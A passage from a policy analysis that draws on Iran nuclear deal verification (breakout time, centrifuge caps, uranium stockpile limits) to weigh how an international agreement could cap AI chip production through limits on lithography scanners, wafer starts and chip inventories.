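Ordinary IAEA inspections would not have been fast enough. The agency defines detection time as the longest acceptable gap between the diversion of material and its discovery. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match the time a country needs to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA puts that conversion time at three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, according to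 the Wisconsin Project. Inspectors working to the 12-month limit could meet the IAEA's standard and still discover a diversion only after the whole breakout time had passed. The JCPOA's daily access and continuous enrichment measurements were meant to reduce the delay at Natanz to days.

The Arms Control Association defends the one-year target by arguing that the deal's realistic aim was to make a breakout difficult and unattractive, since Iran already knew how to build a bomb. On that view, the year did not need to be exact, only long enough that Iran would expect other countries to notice and act before it finished. This argument is persuasive for Natanz, where inspectors were present. It barely applies to a secret plant, and the breakout calculation should not have reassured anyone about that risk.

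### A breakout time for chips

The same reasoning works for a fab:

breakout time = (target chips − chips already held) / (wafer starts per month × good chips per wafer)

For AI chips, a target number of chips takes the place of the significant quantity. If the fab has to switch from other products to AI chips, the breakout time also includes the time a wafer spends in production.

This example uses a fab limited to 10,000 wafer starts a month. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and a large AI processor such as the H100 covers about 800 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by the processor's gives 88 processors, but rectangular processors cannot fill a circular wafer. A common approximation for the loss at the edge reduces the number to about 65, and 60 is a reasonable round figure after allowing for the gaps between processors. Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, so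 the example assumes that 60 percent of the processors work. Each wafer then gives 36 working processors, and the fab makes 360,000 a month.

That may be too low. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates, very roughly, that Nvidia was getting about a million A100-equivalent chips a year from 20,000 wafers, or 50 per wafer. The A100 is about the same size as the H100, so this implies that more than 80 percent of the chips on each wafer were usable, perhaps because Nvidia can sell a chip with a faulty section switched off. At 50 per wafer, the example fab would make 500,000 processors a month. As with the IR-1, the same permitted capacity could produce much more than the inspectors had assumed. Every figure here assumes there is enough memory and packaging to turn the processors into finished AI chips.

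ASML says the whole production process takes up to four months. If the fab has been making phone chips, its first AI processors arrive about four months after it breaks the agreement, which gives other countries time to react. If it was already making AI chips, there is no wait. At four months per wafer, its line holds 40,000 part-finished wafers, enough for 1.44 million processors. An agreement that counted only finished chips would miss these wafers. They are the closest thing in the fab to Iran's reactor-grade uranium, because much of the work on them is already done.

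### Choosing the target

No government or international body has defined a significant quantity of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous capabilities. Several published numbers could serve as a target, but they were chosen for other purposes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses 10,000 chips running for a year as an example of a violation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s or more but might miss a smaller one. By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 2 million chips by June 2030 if past growth continues.

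For a country that holds no AI chips when it starts, the example fab gives these results:

| Target (chips) | Time in production | Including a four-month wait | Wafer starts a month for a one-year breakout, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 4.0 months | 35 |
| 100,000 | 8 days | 4.3 months | 350 |
| 1 million | 2.8 months | 6.8 months | 3,500 |
| 2 million | 5.6 months | 9.6 months | 6,900 |

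For the two smaller targets, almost all the warning comes from the wait. The fab could make 10,000 processors in less than a day. Stretching this to a year would require a limit of 35 wafers a month, which would amount to closing the fab. A production cap can provide a year's warning only if the dangerous number of chips is in the millions. If it is in the thousands, governments would have to rely on tracking chips instead.

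The breakout times in the table also start from zero chips, but any country likely to matter already has some. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that owners in China hold 1.12 million of the frontier AI chips it could not trace to a particular company. Those chips alone would exceed a target of 1 million, so China's breakout time would be zero regardless of its fabs' output. The JCPOA avoided this problem because Iran gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium before it received sanctions relief. A chip agreement would need a similar first step, or it would have to leave chips in monitored data centres out of the count, even though a government could seize them.

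The target would also shrink over time because better algorithms let the same chips do more, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a target of 2 million chips would fall to about 670,000 after one year and 220,000 after two. The example fab's production time would fall from 5.6 months to under three weeks over those two years. To keep the breakout time constant, the parties would have to cut the cap every year, which the JCPOA did not require of Iran.

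*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which two countries pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the country behind secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it loses the benefit of copying as the gap closes. But both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months during the pause, so after two years catching up would take only 5.7 months. Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. He took these inputs from a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the dates mean little in themselves. The more useful point is that the warning time shrinks because the stock of chips keeps growing. A production cap would slow that growth, which is an argument for a cap even where it cannot provide a full year's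 warning by itself.

Like the nuclear version, the chip formula leaves out the time between production and use. The chips still need a building, power and cooling. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A country could avoid most of that delay by building or emptying data centres in advance, so construction time is a less reliable safeguard than the difficulty of building a first nuclear weapon.

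### Permitted output and actual capacity

Under a cap on wafer starts, breakout time depends on how much the fab could make, even if the cap allows less. The JCPOA limited how many centrifuges Iran could have installed, so the 4,550 SWU a year was close to what the plant could physically do. A cap on wafer starts restricts how many wafers a fab may process without reducing its capacity, and a government that breaks the agreement will ignore the cap.

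If the example fab had enough equipment for 40,000 wafer starts a month, it could make 1.44 million processors a month once it broke its limit of 10,000 starts. It would reach a target of 2 million processors in 1.4 months of production, instead of the 5.6 months it would take at the limit. A fab with no spare equipment would have much more trouble speeding up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade takes about two years. A cap meant to guarantee a breakout time would therefore have to limit the fab's machines, including the scanners each wafer needs, as well as its wafer starts.

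## The cap on installed centrifuges, and a cap on lithography tools

The JCPOA's negotiators limited the number of centrifuges at Natanz, and a chip cap would similarly have to limit the number of lithography tools to guarantee a breakout time. Before the deal, Iran had more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz and about 3,000 at Fordow, according to Chin and Lincy. It removed about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2ms from Natanz, and another 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow, and put them in monitored storage. That left the permitted 6,104 centrifuges, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium.

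Centrifuges break down, so the deal needed a rule for replacing them. Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* allowed Iran to replace each failed or damaged IR-1 with one from storage, but the IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed the machine. Without that check, Iran could have claimed that its weaker IR-1s had failed and swapped them for better ones.

Iran could not make new IR-1s until its stock of spares had fallen to 500. After that, it could make them only as fast as machines failed, and the stock could not rise above 500. Iran had about 12,000 spare IR-1s in storage, so it would have had to lose about 11,500 before production could resume. Losing that many in ten years would have meant losing nearly a quarter of the 5,060 centrifuges every year, so in practice the rule came close to a ten-year ban on making IR-1s.

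The centrifuge cap held in the deal's early years. In July 2017, 18 months after the deal took effect, Chin and Lincy judged that Iran was largely keeping to the nuclear restrictions but pressing against some limits and overstepping others. They report that Iran twice exceeded its 130-ton limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but they do not report any excess centrifuges. One likely reason is that a stock of heavy water grows whenever the plant runs, whereas the number of installed centrifuges grows only when someone installs another. The number of installed lithography scanners also grows only when someone installs another, which would make a cap on them easier to keep in the same way.

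### Why the number was not enough

Restricting Iran to the IR-1 model mattered more than the exact number of centrifuges. The 5,060 IR-1s supplied about 4,550 SWU a year. The same number of the weakest European centrifuges, at 40 SWU each, would supply about 202,000. In October 2015 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, called for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, according to Chin and Lincy. Iran would have needed about 211,000 IR-1s for that, or roughly 5,000 centrifuges as capable as the European ones.

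The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* therefore required an agreed template for describing eight centrifuge types, and an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three of them, by Implementation Day. Without these definitions, Iran could have improved the IR-1 and still called it an IR-1. But Annex I did not lower the cap if IR-1s turned out to do more work than expected, so the measurements could settle the argument over their performance without changing how many Iran could run.

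The annex also froze the 30 cascades "in their current configurations". They averaged about 169 centrifuges each and were connected to make reactor-grade uranium. Operators could enrich the uranium further with the same machines by feeding one cascade's product into another. The negotiators had this in mind, because the rules for Fordow required Iran to remove the pipework that allowed "crossover tandem connections" between the four cascades left idle there.

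For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium only with gas centrifuges. Annex I ruled out lasers, electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and several other methods, because a count of centrifuges would not have included them.

### Tracking the parts

The IAEA could not detect centrifuges elsewhere by counting machines at Natanz, so it also tracked the parts Iran would need to build them. The most important part is the rotor, the thin-walled tube that spins inside the casing. Some rotors consist of several shorter tubes joined by flexible sections called bellows.

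Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those already inside centrifuges, and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number every item. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made these parts: flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind fibre into tubes; and mandrels, the cores that give the tubes their shape. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously to check that Iran used it only for permitted centrifuges.

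The monitoring of centrifuge parts was to last 20 years, twice as long as the cap, so inspectors would still have known how many rotors Iran was making after the cap expired. The main weakness was the first inventory. If Iran had hidden a batch of rotors before declaring the rest, every later count could have matched that inventory and still missed the hidden ones.

### How many scanners a fab needs

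For a fab, the counterpart of SWU per centrifuge is the number of wafer exposures a scanner can make. A wafer passes through the EUV scanners once for each pattern they print on it, and each pass counts here as one exposure.

scanners needed = (wafer starts per month × EUV exposures per wafer) / (wafers per hour × hours per month × availability)

Availability is the share of time a scanner is running. Suppose the example fab, which starts 10,000 wafers a month, gives each wafer 20 EUV exposures. It then needs 200,000 exposures a month. If each scanner handles 150 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, it provides 87,600 exposures in a 730-hour month (150 × 730 × 0.8), so the fab needs 2.3 scanners.

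Newer scanners are much faster. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report gives 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D and 230 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. The number of exposures depends on the manufacturing process. Live in the Future, a website whose figures are rough estimates, assumes an average of 13 EUV layers per chip. It also estimates that each scanner makes about 1.4 million exposures a year after downtime, about 70 percent of the NXE:3800E's full speed. With those two figures, the example fab needs only 1.1 scanners.

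The next table keeps availability at 80 percent. A fab cannot install 2.3 scanners, so the last column shows what it could do with three.

| Wafers per hour | EUV exposures per wafer | Scanners needed for 10,000 wafer starts a month | Wafer starts a month with three scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 2.3 | 13,100 |
| 160 (NXE:3600D) | 20 | 2.1 | 14,000 |
| 230 (NXE:3800E) | 20 | 1.5 | 20,100 |
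| 230 (NXE:3800E) | 13 | 1.0 | 31,000 |
| 330 (planned for 2032–2033) | 13 | 0.7 | 44,500 |

If negotiators allowed three scanners based on the old assumptions, a fab could thus start 31,000 wafers a month. At 36 working processors per wafer, it could make 2 million processors in 1.8 months of production, instead of the 5.6 months needed at 10,000 starts a month. Actual output would be lower if some layers needed more light than ASML assumes in its speed ratings, or if other machines slowed production. But the high estimate is safer for setting a cap meant to guarantee a breakout time.

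Individual scanners also matter far more than individual centrifuges. One IR-1 was 0.02 percent of the permitted capacity at Natanz. Each month, one NXE:3800E could support about 10,300 wafer starts at 13 exposures per wafer, or some 370,000 working processors. Ten uncounted centrifuges would hardly have changed Iran's breakout time, but one uncounted scanner could double the example fab's capacity.

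### More wafers from the same machines

ASML can make a scanner faster after a customer has installed it. The NXE:3800E originally processed 195 wafers an hour, and an upgrade raises that to 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The upgrade increases output by 18 percent without a new machine or a new model name. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that ASML upgraded a significant number of these scanners at customers' fabs in 2025.

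ASML sold 67 new lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026, down from 94 in the previous quarter, but its revenue from service and upgrades rose to nearly 2.5 billion euros, according to Techzine's *ASML reports growth despite lower quarterly revenue*. Jacobs reports in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that the company is also working on stronger light sources, which could raise throughput further but will take years to deploy fully. A cap on scanners would therefore have to fix each machine's configuration, including its light source and any software that sets its speed.

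A fab could also reduce the number of exposures. ASML's newest scanners, called High NA, have a larger numerical aperture, so they can print finer detail. One High NA exposure can sometimes replace several on an ordinary EUV scanner. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has approved certain layers of one process for production on either type of scanner, with matching yields. Samsung and TSMC also plan to adopt High NA. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that all three companies have agreed to a technical change that could raise output on these machines by 40 percent.

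The Iran deal required a replacement centrifuge to be the same type as the old one. A similar rule for lithography would stop a fab from replacing an ordinary EUV scanner with a High NA one, but it would be awkward to apply for long. Iran had thousands of spare IR-1 centrifuges, but by the time a fab's old scanner wears out, ASML may sell only faster models.

A cap on combined speed would handle this better. If a fab retired three scanners that each process 160 wafers an hour, it could install two that each process 230, because the total would fall from 480 to 460. Heinonen and Henderson wanted a similar cap for Iran, measured in SWU instead of number of machines. Inspectors would still count scanners, but they would multiply the number of each model and configuration by an agreed speed. High NA machines would need a higher value if they replaced several exposures with one.

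Even identical machines can produce different amounts. In 2020 TSMC estimated that it had about 50 percent of the world's active EUV scanners but had made about 60 percent of all EUV wafers (Cutress 2020, *TSMC*). On those figures, TSMC had made 1.5 times as many wafers per scanner as everyone else combined. TSMC was advertising its own lead, and some of the gap may only mean that its scanners had been in use longer. But the gap suggests that a cap based on average performance would be too loose for the best-run fabs.

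### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chipmakers could get around a cap that covered only EUV scanners by using immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type. These can print fine features through multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, with etching and deposition in between. Tom's Hardware reports that multi-patterning can reach the 7-nanometre and even the 5-nanometre process, but that a 7-nanometre chip then needs up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV.

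If each step is one exposure, the extra lithography is manageable. ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner processes 295 wafers an hour. At 80 percent availability, the example fab would need two of them to make 34 exposures per wafer, or 0.7 of an NXE:3800E EUV scanner to make nine. About three immersion scanners can therefore replace one EUV scanner at 7 nanometres. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025, nearly three times its sales of EUV scanners.

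China has shown that the method works. Its leading foundry, SMIC, made Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor with a 7-nanometre DUV process, according to analysts at TechInsights cited by Tom's Hardware. The process takes much longer than EUV production, and it is unclear whether yields are high enough for large commercial volumes. Still, Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, stockpiling them before Dutch export restrictions tightened. Dassen says ASML's DUV sales in China were again stronger than expected in 2025.

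Poor yields would matter less to a government breaking an agreement than to a company trying to make a profit. If only 20 percent of the processors on each wafer worked, instead of the 60 percent assumed for the example fab, each wafer would give 12 good processors. The fab would then need 30,000 wafer starts a month to make the same 360,000. That would take about six immersion scanners, plus many more etching and deposition machines. The 7-nanometre processors would also be less powerful. These drawbacks make the DUV route slow and wasteful, but still possible.

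The Iran deal banned alternatives to centrifuges, but chip negotiators could not ban DUV scanners, because even a fab with EUV uses them for most of its layers. They would have to count both EUV and DUV scanners, and decide how many immersion scanners a fab could justify for the layers that don't need EUV.

### Which machines to count

American export controls offer a starting point. Under the October 2022 rules, companies need a licence to sell anyone in China 11 types of equipment used only for advanced chips. For a longer list of equipment that works for both old and new chips, the rules depend on the buyer. A Chinese fab making 28-nanometre chips may buy these machines, but one making 14-nanometre chips generally may not. This account comes from *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in 2023 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

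A production cap could use the same division. Inspectors would count the specialised machines wherever they were, and the general-purpose ones only at fabs that could make advanced chips. For lithography, CSIS lists five types, from EUV down to the i-line machines of the 1980s, and concludes that the three governments probably drew their line below immersion DUV. That would be a reasonable line for a cap too, because SMIC has made advanced chips with immersion scanners.

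Etching and deposition machines are harder to cap because fabs use them at every process node, and a limit tight enough to restrict AI chips could easily hold up other production. They would still be worth registering. Each extra exposure in multi-patterning adds etching and deposition steps, so a fab that buys far more of these machines than its declared process requires may be preparing to make advanced chips without EUV. A register is practical because TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* (2026) already breaks down the machines in use by type, including lithography, deposition and etching.

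### The world's EUV scanners

Live in the Future estimates that 280 EUV scanners were active before this year's deliveries. ASML presumably knows the exact number, but no official total is available. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 48 scanners in 2025.

The number of EUV scanners in use is about to rise quickly. ASML (2026) puts its capacity at around 65 ordinary EUV scanners this year, plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent in 2028. If it makes both increases and sells every scanner, it will add about 260 in three years, nearly as many as were in use at the start. Demand looks set to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). A treaty that took three years to negotiate would therefore have to limit almost twice as many scanners, many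 of them only just paid for.

A worldwide cap on scanners would also be a very blunt way to limit AI chips. At 36 working processors per wafer, 10 million processors the size of an H100 take about 280,000 wafers. If each scanner makes the estimated 1.4 million exposures a year, fewer than three could print the EUV layers on those wafers in a year. Even if real fabs achieve only a third of that rate, eight scanners would be enough, which is less than 3 percent of the 280 scanners. The rest mostly print other processors and memory. If governments removed half the world's EUV scanners, chipmakers could still prioritize AI processors and make fewer phone chips.

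The comparison with centrifuges has a serious weakness, because Natanz only enriched uranium, while lithography scanners also make chips that aren't for AI. A scanner cap could work at particular fabs that governments permit to make AI chips, but inspectors would have to check that other fabs weren't making them. At those other fabs, the limit would have to apply to the chips themselves.

### Checking the count

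Counting EUV scanners should be much easier than counting centrifuges. Iran built its own machines, so the IAEA had to monitor factories belonging to the government it was checking. Every EUV scanner comes from ASML, and each NXE:3800E costs about $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware. An inspectorate could use ASML's shipment and installation records to list every serial number, then send inspectors to confirm each machine's location.

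ASML's public figures would not be detailed enough. ASML gives its 2025 sales as 535 systems but elsewhere reports 300 new and 27 used lithography systems for the same year. The larger figure presumably includes measuring and inspection tools. An agreement would need to define each type of tool, much like the template for centrifuges. It would also need to cover resales. ASML sold another 17 used lithography systems in the first half of 2026, and private sales between owners would not appear in its figures. Owners would have to report every transfer, as Iran had to report changes in its rotor inventory.

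A cap on lithography tools could treat the optics as the equivalent of centrifuge rotors. ASML's EUV scanners depend on extremely precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. An unsigned analysis on longform.social, which is not a strong source, argues that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output. The logic is sound if no one else can make the mirrors. Inspectors could number each set of optics as it left Zeiss and match it to a scanner, a declared spare or a scrapped part. If more sets left Zeiss than ASML could account for, someone might be secretly assembling or repairing scanners. Zeiss's polishing and coating equipment would correspond to Iran's flow-forming machines.

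Inspectors could number the light sources in the same way, which would help them detect unreported upgrades. Counting mirrors would not reveal these upgrades, because a faster scanner may keep the same optics.

DUV scanners would be harder to track because Japanese firms make them too. The Netherlands and Japan had more than 99 percent of the scanner market in 2019, according to CSIS. TechInsights, a commercial analysis firm, already compiles shipment figures for each type of scanner from company reports and supplier information in *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026). These figures give inspectors an independent check on the manufacturers' declarations, but only for reported sales.

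The main gap is that a country could build its own scanners. China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment sells DUV machines, although in 2023 CSIS judged them more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. If Chinese firms began to make good immersion scanners, ASML's records would not show how many existed. Inspectors would then need the kind of access they had in Iran, with a declared inventory of lenses and light sources and continuous monitoring of the factories that made them.

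## The uranium stockpile limit, and limits on wafer output and chip inventories

A limit on machines slows production but does not stop the product from piling up. At 0.9 SWU a year each, the 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz could make about 1,450 kilograms of reactor-grade UF6 a year, so Iran could have reached its 300-kilogram limit from nothing in two and a half months. After that it had to stop the machines or get rid of enriched uranium as fast as it made it. A chip agreement would face the same problem, because a fab with a fixed number of scanners still makes chips every day.

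### The rules on uranium stocks

Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment (paragraph 28) and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of UF6 (paragraph 56) for 15 years, five years longer than the cap on centrifuges. The 300 kilograms included "the equivalent in different chemical forms", so Iran could not avoid the limit by converting the gas to oxide powder. Under paragraph 57, Iran could dilute any excess to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium, and it lost the enrichment work in both cases.

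The main exception was reactor fuel. Paragraph 59 exempted Russian fuel for Russian-supplied reactors, and other foreign-made fuel once the supplier and the Iranian authorities had certified it. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a Technical Working Group of the Joint Commission agreed that it could not readily be converted back into UF6. The fuel might qualify because it contained impurities, such as neutron-absorbing "burnable poisons", or because it would have to be dissolved and purified first. The IAEA would then monitor production to check that Iran followed the approved process.

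Stricter rules applied to uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Iran had to make it into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, sell it abroad or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. Iran also could not build a plant to turn plates or scrap back into gas. If Iran could not find a supplier for more of this fuel, the other parties would provide the oxide in lots of about 5 kilograms. They would send each new lot only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had used the previous one for fuel or for targets to irradiate in the reactor.

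### How Iran got down to 300 kilograms

Iran met the limit mainly by shipping uranium out. A ship left for Russia on 28 December 2015 with over 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) of low-enriched uranium materials, according to *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, partly from Kazakhstan (Sanger and Kramer, 2015, *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia*). Mull (2015) told the US Senate in December that Iran would dilute the remaining excess. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed in January that the stock was within the limit.

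The Joint Commission (2015) approved a plan for Iran to send some of this material, its partly made fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, abroad and get it back for future use.

### The dispute over waste and residues

Some enriched uranium stayed in Iran as waste, laboratory residue or powder stuck in pipes. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, September 2016) reported that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted some of it before the deal took effect. The exemptions covered low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste, and laboratory contaminants enriched to nearly 20 percent. A senior official told Albright and Stricker that the waste would otherwise have put Iran over the 300-kilogram limit.

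The Commission was also considering what to do about another 100 to 200 kilograms in a mothballed plant that had converted UF6 to oxide powder. This uranium still counted towards the limit. American officials had said in 2015 that they expected Iran to empty the plant.

The US State Department (2016) denied that the Commission had loosened the deal. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said Iran had not held more than 300 kilograms of "usable" low-enriched uranium since Implementation Day. Reporters pointed out that the word "usable" did not appear in the limit. Kirby would not say whether the Commission had granted exemptions, because its work was confidential.

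The parties published the decisions that December. Press TV (2016), an Iranian state broadcaster, quoted a passage that excluded contaminated solid waste "deemed unrecoverable" from the stockpile. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) put Iran's liquid and solid waste at more than 100 kilograms. That figure is the weight of the waste, not of the uranium in it.

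The critics were right about the wording, because the deal exempted fabricated fuel that was hard to convert back, but not waste. The State Department had a better case on the quantities, since another 100 kilograms of UF6 would have shortened Iran's breakout time by a little under a month. But Albright and Stricker argued that separating uranium from such waste is usually straightforward, and that a government rushing to build a bomb might make the effort even if it would not be worthwhile in peacetime. The Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* added that even a small exemption would make later ones harder to refuse.

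In January 2017 the Joint Commission approved another exemption, this time with a physical test (Joint Commission, 2017). Iran had to flush the powder plant's equipment with depleted uranium until the material coming out was no richer than natural uranium. The Commission would then treat whatever remained inside as unrecoverable, provided that for 15 years from Implementation Day Iran did not build a plant that could recover it. During the flushing, for up to 120 days, the uranium in the equipment would not count toward the stockpile limit. In *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, Albright (2017) warned that the depleted uranium might not mix completely with the material inside.

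Reuters' *Iran's enriched uranium stock roughly a third of amount allowed* (2017) reports that Iran had come close to the 300-kilogram limit before large amounts of uranium in pipes stopped counting toward its official stock, which then fell by half. Iran stayed under the limit until 2019, but in early 2017 much of its margin came from this change in what counted.

### How inspectors measured the uranium

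Inspectors could check the 3.67 percent ceiling with on-line enrichment monitors. A detector on a pipe counts the gamma rays that U-235 gives off, while pressure and temperature sensors show the total amount of uranium gas in it. Comparing the two gives the enrichment level. Without such a monitor, inspectors have to take samples and wait for a laboratory to analyse them. The deal also allowed electronic seals that report their status to inspectors, and automatic collection of the monitors' readings.

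A monitor covers only the pipe it is attached to, so inspectors also needed to look for pipework that bypassed it. They could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz every day if they asked.

Inspectors checked the 300-kilogram limit with material accounting, in which the closing stock should equal the opening stock plus production, minus exports and dilution. In spring 2016 the IAEA (2016) verified that Iran had recovered 35.7 kilograms of enriched uranium from the powder plant and diluted 12 kilograms from other stocks. Later that year the IAEA (2016) found that Iran had overestimated how much uranium was still in the plant's pipes, and asked it to revise the figure. An overestimate matters because uranium recorded as being in the pipes but not there could be somewhere else. The agency reported continuing technical discussions but no missing uranium.

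The IAEA (2024) counts uranium still passing through the enrichment plants as part of the total stockpile. A chip agreement would likewise need to count part-finished wafers still on a fab's production line.

### Limits on capacity, output and stocks of chips

A chip agreement could limit capacity by counting scanners, output by counting wafer starts, or stocks by counting finished chips, but none of these limits would be enough alone.

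A scanner cap does not control what the scanners print, so a fab could switch them from phone processors to AI processors without installing anything. A cap on wafer starts limits production while the fab complies, but it leaves any spare equipment ready for a breakout and lets chips accumulate for years. An inventory cap prevents that accumulation but not a rapid increase later. A country with 1 million chips under such a cap and a fab able to start 40,000 wafers a month could make another million in about three weeks of production.

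The limits on output and stocks also have to be consistent with each other. Once old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive, the number in use equals yearly output multiplied by working life. At 10,000 wafer starts a month, the example fab makes 4.3 million processors a year. If each lasts five years, the stock levels off at about 21.6 million, slightly more than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist now. Keeping the stock at 1 million would limit production to 200,000 a year, or about 460 wafer starts a month.

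The JCPOA had no separate limit on yearly production and did not need one, because Iran could dilute or export any enriched uranium above the stockpile limit. Chips cannot be diluted, so a fab that had reached an inventory cap would have to stop making AI chips, destroy the excess, or send it to a place where inspectors could watch it.

### Counting wafer starts

Inspectors could estimate wafer starts in several ways:

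| Method | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of blank wafers | The number of wafers available to the fab | Fabs use some wafers for tests, can polish and reuse old ones, and can stockpile blanks before the agreement |
| Photoresist purchases | Roughly how many layers the fab prints | The amount per layer varies, and a process with fewer layers leaves enough resist for more wafers |
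| Masks | Which designs the fab can print | One set can print thousands of wafers, and the fab could hide another set |
| The fab's production software | The route of each batch through the machines | The fab controls the software and could keep a second set of records |
| Electricity | Whether the fab is running | Clean-room air systems and vacuum pumps use power even when few wafers are moving |
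| Inspectors and cameras | Wafers entering the line | Part-finished wafers could arrive from another fab and join the line later |

Small errors in these measurements could hide a lot of chips. Suppose 12,000 blank wafers leave the example fab's store in a month, and the fab declares 2,000 of them as test wafers. If it uses only 1,000 for tests, the other 1,000 could yield 36,000 undeclared processors. Similarly, the EUV resist needed for 10,000 wafers with 20 layers each would cover about 15,400 wafers with 13 layers.

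The most reliable method would probably be an automatic counter at the start of the line, the nearest equivalent to an on-line enrichment monitor. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that typically hold 25 each, so 10,000 wafer starts a month is only about 13 carriers a day. Inspectors could compare the count with the scanners' own logs. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, 10,000 wafers should produce 200,000. If the logs showed 240,000, the fab would have to explain the extra 40,000, which is enough for another 2,000 wafers. The explanation might be innocent, since fabs sometimes strip off a badly printed layer of resist and print it again.

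Staff could help expose false records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. A fab employs many people who would notice a hidden production line, although a government could threaten them or their families.

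Inspectors would then have to account for the processors on each wafer. The example fab's 10,000 wafers a month have room for 600,000 processors, of which 360,000 work and 240,000 fail. If the real yield were 65 percent but the fab declared 60 percent, it could record 30,000 good processors a month as scrap and keep them, which would give it 360,000 in a year. The dispute over Iran's waste involved a similar problem, but the quantities here would be far larger relative to the cap. Some processors that really did fail would also be useful with their faulty sections switched off. An agreement should require the fab to destroy all rejected processors in front of inspectors, including those it considers unusable.

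### Telling AI processors from other chips

Counting wafers is easier than identifying the chips on them. AI processors can share a production line with server processors, graphics processors and chips for network equipment. All of these use the same scanners, blank wafers and resist.

Size is a helpful but unreliable clue to whether a chip is an AI processor. A scanner can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) in one exposure, and an H100-sized processor nearly fills it, but some server and network chips are also very large. A designer could avoid a size limit by splitting an AI processor into several smaller chips and joining them during packaging, as some manufacturers already do.

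Inspectors could look for the circuits that multiply matrices, but phone and graphics processors have these too. Inspectors would also need to know how many of these circuits a chip has, how fast they run, and how quickly the chip can exchange data with memory and other chips. The design files contain those details, but Nvidia and its competitors would be reluctant to show them to foreign inspectors. As a compromise, a small team could check each design once and record the pattern on its masks. Inspectors at the fab could then check that the masks in use matched the approved set without seeing the design files.

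Koopmanschap and Barten avoid part of this problem by excluding consumer graphics processors and ordinary computer processors from their analysis. They leave open whether someone could use those chips to break an agreement. An agreement that excluded the same chips would encourage companies to sell AI processors as graphics cards.

### Packaging and memory as places to count

AI chips are easier to recognise in the packaging plant, where the processor and its high-bandwidth memory are joined. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin base that carries the wiring between them. Koopmanschap and Barten say no alternative currently matches it in scale or yield. A limit on packaging would also not affect most phone chips, since they do not need this kind of assembly.

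Counting processors at the packaging stage comes late, because a fab can make them for months and store them before anyone packages them. Packaging lines also don't need EUV scanners, so a country could probably build them in secret more easily than an advanced fab. Packaging methods that compete with CoWoS may also improve, particularly if a cap makes CoWoS scarce.

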